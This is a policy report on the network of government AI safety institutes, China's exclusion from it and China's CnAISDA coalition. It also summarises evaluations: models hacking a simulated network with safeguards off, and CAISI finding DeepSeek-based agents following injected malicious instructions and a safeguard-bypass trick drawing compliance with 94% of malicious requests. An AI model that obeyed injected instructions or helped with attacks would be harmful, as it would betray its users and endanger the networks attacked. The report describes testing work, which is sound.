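# China's exclusion and the Global South's limited place in the network of government AI safety institutes

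## Government AI safety institutes and the network they formed

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and others followed within months. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes, or offices that did similar work, in a group. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The members compare methods, run some tests together and publish advice on testing. China is not a member, although its developers work close to the frontier of AI, and Kenya is the only member from Africa or Latin America. The members hope their advice will be used well beyond the ten, so countries outside the Network have to decide what to do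 with advice they did not help write.

### What an institute does

Just before the Network first met, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The paper sorts the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance. Researchers study how models behave and fail, testers examine particular models (often before release), and staff turn the lessons into guidance for companies and public bodies.

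Most of the institutes were small. In late 2024 their annual budgets were around $10 million, and the better-established institutes employed 20 to 30 people. The British institute was an exception, with about £50 million a year. The institutes also have different institutional homes. The British one belongs to a government department, while Singapore's developed inside a university. Japan's has its secretariat in a public agency, and twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, according to J-AISI (2026), the institute's own presentation. Only the EU's member, the AI Office, also enforces a law.

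The institutes' main activity is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The British institute, which changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, published the results of one evaluation on 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break into a well-defended network with no human help. Unlike an earlier simulation, it had no deliberately planted weak route for a model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the work took five months. A security firm helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

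The institute then ran three OpenAI models against the network. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in usage costs. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 attempts that ran to completion, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These figures measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could do with them, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and a misconfiguration gave the models extra access at the start.

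A government that wants to repeat this needs security specialists, months of preparation, and a company willing to hand over a model, preferably before release and with its safeguards off. AISI had all three, but most governments do not, which largely explains why the institutes looked for partners.

### Why governments wanted a network

Allen and Adamson's first argument was about vocabulary. In 2024 the institutes had no agreed meaning for basic terms such as a "frontier" model (one of the most capable at a given time) or a "secure" system, and no agreed steps for testing one. If every country measures safety in its own way, a company selling in ten countries may have to prove the same thing ten times. With common measures, governments can still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they would at least be reading off the same ruler. The US government had the same worry. In NIST's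 *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the fact sheet for the Network's launch, officials hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency that houses the American institute.)

Cost was another reason. An institute with 25 staff cannot cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and every language its citizens speak, so dividing the work saves money.

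Access to models is harder to pool. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that sharing results would keep all the institutes informed even if companies opened their models to only a few. But they also noted that a company may be less willing to give one institute access if it expects nine others to receive the findings, and that governments guard results that touch on national security. They advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network. Partners can therefore share methods much more easily than models or the most sensitive findings, and published methods have become the Network's main product.

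The Network also had a political motive, which CSIS openly acknowledged. Its paper, partly funded by Microsoft, lists extending US leadership among the reasons for the Network. CSIS argued that because most frontier companies are American, Washington should help shape the practices that other governments would apply to them. The EU was the obvious case, since its AI Office was about to draw up a code for developers of the largest models and might borrow from the Network's work. A think tank's advice is not government policy, but it shows that some of the Network's early supporters cared a good deal about who took part.

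### The Network's history, 2024 to 2026

Several institutes first cooperated in pairs. The United States and the United Kingdom signed an agreement in April 2024, and the United Kingdom made further arrangements with Canada and France. The wider group began at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not define "key partners", and they qualified almost all of their proposals for joint work with "may include" or "where appropriate".

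In September 2024 the US government announced the network's first meeting and listed ten "initial members". The list included Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, and omitted Germany and Italy, which had signed and have since taken part only through the EU. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) gave no reason for either change. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners".

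| | Seoul Statement, May 2024 | San Francisco launch, November 2024 | Seoul meeting, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Signed | Member | Member |
| Kenya | Did not sign | Member | Member |
| Germany, Italy | Signed | Only through the EU | Only through the EU |

The ten members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools beyond this small membership, with countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development".

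The Network also had a first result to discuss. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent things that are not in a text it has been given. NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results. This finding makes the best case for the Network's existence, because competent institutes can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test differently, and the scores mean little until they agree on the set-up.

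By the next summer the political mood had shifted. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025 and discussed renaming the Network too. Some members objected and the proposal failed, according to the head of the South Korean institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). Technical work continued, and around the time of the meeting the Network published its third joint test, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) reported. It tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

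The network adopted its new name at its next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025, and Britain became Network Coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and stressed that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI. A year earlier, the mission statement had put more weight on understanding risks and minimising harm. The renaming may have been a retreat from safety, but limiting the network to measurement also meant its members had to agree on less, which probably helped keep all ten in the network.

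The United States stayed in the Network. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed and five questions they left open, which the Network published in February 2026. The US agency NIST published its own notice, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members agreed, among other things, that testers should state their aims in advance and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but they left open what testers should keep secret.

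The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, having just finished their first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024. Singapore, Canada and France had each written a paper on one of February's open questions, and the Network planned to turn next to AI agents. The first document has a sizeable gap because it leaves out tests of agents, so anyone hoping to build something like Zero Energy will need to find detailed instructions elsewhere.

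### How a country becomes a member

As of November 2024, Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join the Network, or for making any other decision. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body of its own. It had no secretariat. The British and American institutes, with some help from other US agencies, organised the meetings and circulated information. Members were due to discuss governance and structure in San Francisco, but the mission statement they adopted there contains no rules on admission or voting.

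The public record shows little change since then. The announcement of December 2025, the list of February 2026 and the publications of July 2026 contain no membership criteria and no mention of a secretariat. Britain now coordinates the network, which the United States previously chaired. The ten members may have agreed on rules in private, but governments that want to join cannot read them.

The membership shows that a country did not need an institute to join. When the Network launched, Kenya and Australia had not yet made clear whether they would set one up, and the mission statement allows for other "government mandated offices". Countries did not need to have signed the Seoul Statement either, since Kenya joined without signing it, and signing did not guarantee membership, since Germany and Italy signed but were not members. All ten members were on the list that the US government announced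 in September 2024, though it is unclear how far Washington consulted the others about it.

It is also unclear who could admit an eleventh member today. CSIS described the early Network as working by consensus, or by letting members opt in to projects, because they had not agreed on any other way to make decisions. The attempt to rename the Network in July 2025 fits that description, since objections from "some members" were enough to stop it. If admission works the same way, a few members, or even one, could keep a candidate out without giving a reason.

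Both think tanks anticipated this problem and proposed remedies. Allen and Adamson wanted to open the Network to more countries, provided that each first showed enough expertise to contribute. They insisted that their aim was not "an elite club". Adan and colleagues preferred tiered membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries at an earlier stage would be associates, and other governments, companies and universities could observe. Both proposals were meant to balance the benefits of expansion against its risks. More members would bring legitimacy and knowledge of risks that the present ten may overlook, but they would also slow the work down, and some would be less able to protect sensitive information. The Network has not publicly adopted either scheme, and its only members are still the "initial" ten of 2024.

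### Who was in the room

Whatever Allen and Adamson hoped, the Network is a club, meaning a body of any size whose existing members decide who may join. The G7 is another. A near-universal body, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international air travel, is open to states in general, and almost all of them have joined.

The Network publishes technical guidance, which is not binding by itself. For example, testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends comparing a representative sample of those grades with human judgements. A tester who skips this step may get bad results but breaks no law. Guidance becomes binding only when someone else makes it so, for instance when a regulator writes it into a rule or a customer writes it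 into a contract.

A club's guidance can also become a bloc standard, used by one group of politically aligned countries while another group uses something different. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and most of its European allies broadcast colour television in one format, and most of Western Europe used another. But outsiders may instead adopt a club's guidance because it is useful or because their trading partners expect it.

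There is a reasonable argument that the guidance is just as usable regardless of who helped write it. The Network's document is free to read, and the Network expects businesses and governments outside it to need good testing as much as those inside. Checking a machine's grades against a person's, for example, is as sensible in Brasília or Beijing as in London, and anyone can test the method.

The opposing argument is that before readers see the text, authors have already decided which risks and languages come first and how much money and computing power a tester is assumed to have. Participants also hear the arguments behind each recommendation, which matters because small differences in method can change the results. And a government may refuse even good guidance because a rival wrote it.

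Older international rules offer a way to test these views. If presence matters most, rules written by a few countries should not have spread to others until those few let them take part. If presence matters little, most of the world should now follow some rules that a handful of governments wrote alone.

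## Why China was left out of the Network

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China signed a declaration that promised support for "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The Network began a year later without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, traces the period between the two events and finds no announcement that China had been left out.

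### From Bletchley to San Francisco

At Bletchley, the British hosts invited the Chinese government's representatives to some sessions and kept them out of others. Beijing had sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and some American officials reportedly opposed their presence, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, an article by the researchers Elmgren and Guest written for the week of the San Francisco meeting.

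The Seoul Statement came out of a leaders' session held by video on 21 May 2024. *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024) reported that China did not take part in that session, although Britain's technology department said the Chinese government was attending the wider summit. On the same day Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed voluntary safety commitments alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. It is unclear whether China declined to sign the governments' statement or never had the chance.

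The American hosts did not invite China to the San Francisco gathering as a member. Individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina. In a recorded speech to the gathering, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported.

### What officials said and what analysts guessed

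Schumer was blunt, but he had no part in running the Network, and the officials who did were vaguer. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's phrase "allies and like-minded partners" suggests a criterion that China would not meet, though she did not give it as the reason for China's absence. She sounded fairly open in an interview carried in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. She said officials were still working out who else "might come in terms of scientists", and that every country ought to be able to agree on preventing AI from being applied to nuclear weapons or bioterrorism.

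The rest is inference. DigiChina called the back story "unclear" and reported three theories that observers were discussing in private: Chinese bureaucracy had been slow to create an institute, the organisers had wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials had feared that they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

Elmgren and Guest described several obstacles on the Chinese side. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local safety body, and both wanted promotion to the national level. Prestige was also a problem, since a government that hopes to lead on AI governance does not want to be seen copying a British and American invention. If Chinese officials expected Washington to block them anyway, they had little reason to settle the domestic quarrel and build an institute.

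China's absence from the Network is better explained by exclusion than by its lack of a national institute. Kenya and Australia had no institute in November 2024 either, and the organisers waived the requirement for them. They could have done the same for China. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified several government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work that the organisers could have approached, and the new Beijing institute had hosted the British one for a meeting just a month before the San Francisco meeting. However, China made exclusion easy by having no official candidate and by not publicly asking for a seat.

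China's lack of an AI safety institute could no longer explain its exclusion after February 2025, when a coalition of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA said its purpose was to represent China in dialogue with institutes abroad. DigiChina thought this might make membership possible but expected opposition to continue, especially after the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Western observers.

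The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026. CnAISDA has not publicly said that it applied, and no member has publicly said that it objected. The members may never have made a decision about China. The Network has no published admission procedure, so they could keep a country out indefinitely by leaving the matter off the agenda.

### The American institute's new task

American policy had also changed by then. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) listed three obstacles to contact between CnAISDA and the United States: doubts about the future of the American institute, an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries.

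The American institute continued under the name CAISI, with new duties. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems, how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the risk that foreign systems carry security vulnerabilities or hostile influence.

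This was a smaller change than the new vocabulary suggests. Just before the San Francisco meeting, the old institute had become chair of a national-security taskforce that included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. But while Raimondo had talked in 2024 about risks that China and the United States both wanted to avoid, her successor, Howard Lutnick, introduced a CAISI report in September 2025 as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

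For that report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

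A company in Nairobi or Paris would want to know those last two numbers regardless of its view of the US government. Other parts of the report served narrower American policy aims, such as the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. Lutnick's summary that "American AI dominates" also fits poorly with CAISI's own observation that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

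CAISI seems very unlikely to sponsor a Chinese application while it has orders to treat Chinese systems as an adversary's. In principle it could do both, since arms inspectors have long worked with the governments they inspect, but such cooperation requires an agreement, and CAISI tests Chinese models without one.

### Testing a Chinese model without China

CAISI can do this because China's leading developers publish their models' weights. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud machines, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

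The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To turn the scores into a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

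p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap implies that the American model would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time.

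The overall figure hides a very uneven pattern.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

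DeepSeek's own technical report, however, used benchmarks the company had chosen, and on these V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI replied that it had fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and that some were private, so no developer could have trained a model on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

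These are good precautions, and I-know-better suspicion of an "adversary" evaluation does not explain the gap away. But privacy has a cost too.

DeepSeek did badly on PortBench, a test that nobody outside CAISI can repeat, even though the Network agreed in February 2026 that tests should be repeatable. CAISI has promised a fuller description. The eight-month figure also depends on weighting all five fields equally. A buyer who mainly wants mathematics would see almost no gap, while one worried about hacking would see a large one.

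CAISI did not slant every result against China. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

In July 2026 two Network members, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on the 23rd. Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated company network with 32 steps from entry to full takeover, Kimi K3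 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers called these results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what they could run. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also pointed out that the top American models, which averaged 76.2% on the same tasks, were unnamed. So a reader in Beijing could not check the comparison.

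The most useful finding for Moonshot was probably that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The two institutes published this a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. If they had had a working arrangement with a Chinese counterpart, they might have passed the finding on before the model's release. A fix would have done more good then, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

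### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers are months behind American ones, which matters to the argument about a seat because a network can more easily ignore a country that is years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model to match the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached the score 93 days before 3 December 2026. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

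Other estimates are larger, mostly because they measure something else. The British institute focused on hacking, and Clark (2026) quoted its figures in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cited an average from the research group Epoch AI for open models from any country.

| Published | Models | Measured on | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, equally weighted | About 8 months |
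| July 2026, Clark, quoting the British institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | Open models in general | General index | About 4 months on average |
| December 2026, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |

Each row of the table measures the gap differently, so the drop from eight months to three does not show that the gap is shrinking. UK AISI did find that the gap narrowed on its own tests, from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. But the institute warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in American models' hacking ability, and Kimi K3's results in July suggest the warning was sound. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka noted, and so may Chinese companies.

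### What members could safely share

This closeness is the first argument for giving China a seat. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders wherever the model behind it was built, and companies face fewer conflicting rules if the main AI powers test in similar ways. Americans also have a direct interest, since businesses across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that were hard to track, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November.

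The same report shows why it would be so hard to persuade Washington to give China a seat. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and includes an annex on the Chinese military's cyber force and Zhipu, the company that signed the commitments in Seoul. Even the direct talks on AI that the two governments arranged in 2026 are vulnerable to suspicion about access, verification and relative advantage, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

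The weight this distrust deserves depends on what the members would share. Adan and colleagues listed some material that carries very little risk, starting with institutional lessons such as how a government set up its institute and what it hopes to achieve. A rival gains almost nothing from knowing how Singapore recruits its testers, for example. The members would not gain much from similar information about China either, so the low risk is more a reason not to worry about giving China a seat than a reason to offer one.

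Definitions of an AI incident are just as harmless to share and considerably more valuable. If American and Chinese bodies count different things as incidents, they cannot tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common worldwide, or be sure they mean the same thing when one warns the other. The remaining objection is Schumer's worry that China would help write the rules, but keeping definitions secret would do nothing to prevent that.

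Test software is already shared across borders. The British institute has released a toolkit called Inspect, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. Sharing test questions is riskier, because a private test such as PortBench loses its value if developers can train on it, and the Shanghai laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, exists partly to support China's AI industry. Members could share the software without sharing the questions.

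Sharing methods for drawing out a model's full abilities is much riskier. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to give it better instructions, tools or more time, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more out of its own systems. Adan and colleagues include these methods among the things an institute might reasonably withhold.

The best reason to keep China out is the risk of sharing detailed test results on cyber and biological weapons, which can reveal which attacks work and which defences fail. CSIS noted that institutes may also face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Some American companies would surely stop providing unreleased models if they thought the findings might reach Beijing.

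The need for secrecy justifies withholding the most sensitive material from China, but it does not explain why China should have no say in what counts as an incident. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for testing national-security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. This would exclude some current members as well, but Kenya can belong to the Network without seeing those methods.

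A more practical doubt is what China would contribute. CnAISDA did not appear to test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it, though some of its member institutions did. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the Shanghai laboratory had published its own evaluations of frontier risks, but that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere. On this evidence, the Network could expect useful technical work from a few Chinese laboratories but could be much less sure that Chinese developers would act on it.

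### A seat without a vote

In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a tiered membership, partly to separate these kinds of information. Only core members would see everything the Network shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associates would receive selected material and join working groups without a vote, and observers would contribute to particular projects.

Under the proposal, China could become an associate, a status that would also suit a capable country that core members wanted to keep at a distance. If core members found even that too close, the Network could leave out the Chinese government and admit particular people or institutions as observers. The candidates included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. Projects with a fixed end date would be a good place to start, because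 a failed collaboration would end with the project.

Associate status handles the information problem well, because China could help define incidents and compare test software while the core members kept their weapons results to themselves. It is a poor solution to the prestige problem, because the proposal expected Britain and the United States to hold the permanent posts in the secretariat. If Elmgren and Guest were right that Beijing disliked following an Anglo-American lead, China would have found it hard to accept a seat without a vote beneath those two governments. Observer status avoids some of that awkwardness because a scientist can attend without committing a government, and it is close to what happened informally in San Francisco.

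China also had no obvious candidate for an associate seat in November 2024, because no single Chinese body could speak for the country's safety researchers. CnAISDA took on that role three months later, but the Network had not created an associate seat.

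## China's AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA's founders presented it on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the audience that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in talks and joint work with other such institutes. More than 60 AI specialists took part, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Xue's institute, which helped organise the event. One of the foreign speakers, Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank, called a global network of safety institutes key to governing AI.

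CnAISDA is a coalition of eight pre-existing institutions. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences takes part through its Institute of Automation. Three are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development. An earlier IAPS survey described most of the eight.

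Unlike the association's other members, CCID had little to do with AI policy. It coordinates more than 20 industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and one of its arms serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might provide office support, or represent economic development among members who mostly worry about safety.

### What the Chinese name adds

CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is the more accurate word, because the eight members keep their own identities and the coalition has no visible staff of its own. Singer and colleagues suggested that the founders may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the international Network. If so, they did not coordinate well, because Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the body's best-known advocate, used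 "Network" in an English-language newspaper article the same week.

The word order also differs, with safety first in the English name and development first in the Chinese, which may mean that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and DigiChina noted that balancing security with development is one of President Xi Jinping's central themes. Chinese officials could therefore read the name as a promise to keep AI politically and militarily secure, while foreigners would think of models escaping human control.

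The proposals that CnAISDA circulated at its launch also differ between languages. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version calls for early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold is a bigger commitment because somebody has to decide in advance what would count as crossing it. One loose translation is weak evidence, but the difference is in the same direction as the one in the name.

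### Rival bids and a compromise

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". People who wanted an institute could now cite a party document, although the goal did not necessarily require an institute.

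Several groups then put themselves forward, including the two local safety bodies. Shanghai's had appeared in July, and Beijing's followed in September under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation. Websites also appeared claiming to belong to China's institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and a slide in his September speech at the United Nations named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA has the same name in Chinese, so the name, and perhaps the outline of the coalition, existed five months before the Paris summit.

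Neither local body was among the eight members, but one of their people, Zeng, was listed as an expert on CnAISDA's website. His two institutions overlap heavily. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks, lists both the Beijing institute and the Institute of Automation as employers for most of its authors, including Zeng.

Singer and colleagues concluded that a coalition spared the government from "picking winners". Canada, France and India had also recently divided the job among existing organisations, so the founders could copy a foreign model without looking second-rate. But the compromise left every institution without the authority, money or staff that a winner would have had.

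### The people and the state

CnAISDA's standing rests mostly on four people. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has publicly praised his work. He is also one of the country's bluntest speakers on the dangers of AI, and said at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and once chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 principles on AI ethics. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

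Fu Ying provides the diplomatic experience, although CnAISDA's website did not list her. In her article, she called for the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She also argued that open models were safer in one respect, because outsiders can find their faults. Developers cannot recall published weights, so this argument is in tension with CnAISDA's launch proposals for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading.

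The government's role has become a little clearer. In Paris the founders claimed official support, but no official confirmed it. Huo Fupeng did so in July 2025, when he said publicly that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* identified this as the first such confirmation. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that reports on Chinese AI safety and also does some of the work.)

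The British institute is part of a government department, whose minister answers for it. DigiChina found no sign that CnAISDA was a government office, but the state supervises all eight of its members, so it is hardly private either. Most likely, officials approved of CnAISDA and might one day give it more to do, but had not yet made it responsible for anything.

### CnAISDA beside the British institute

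Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in conversations abroad. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. These sources were much better evidence than CnAISDA's own website, which was only in English and had several dead links. But CnAISDA was four months old at the time, and few institutions have accomplished much by that age.

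A follow-up article in AI Frontiers later that year reported little change. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that it was not trying to instruct Chinese companies or brief local officials.

| Function | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA itself | CnAISDA's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Its own staff test frontier models | No testing of its own | Several run tests |
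| Access to developers | Some companies hand over models before release | No known agreements | CAICT collects companies' safety pledges |
| Research | Over 100 staff, about £50 million a year | No research team or budget | Universities and laboratories publish regularly |
| Advice to government | Part of a government department | No defined role | Leading figures advise officials personally |
| Representation abroad | Coordinates the Network | Main activity | Some have their own foreign partners |

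The British institute's own testing gives Britain findings to share abroad. In April 2026 its staff tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. CnAISDA, by contrast, took on the role of representing China abroad first and has to rely on its members for findings.

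CnAISDA comes closest to having leverage in its access to developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more, and support research on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that CAICT asked the companies for details of their safety teams and test data by mid-March and pointed them to similar policies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

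CnAISDA became the host for these pledges in July 2025, when it ran a safety session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version added a promise to take part in international discussions and a vague one about preventing risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI counted five new signatories in addition to the original 17, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. CAICT published the companies' disclosures as 43 common practices, with little about what any one company did. None of this gives CnAISDA the right to inspect models. The British institute has no such right either, but companies have let it inspect theirs.

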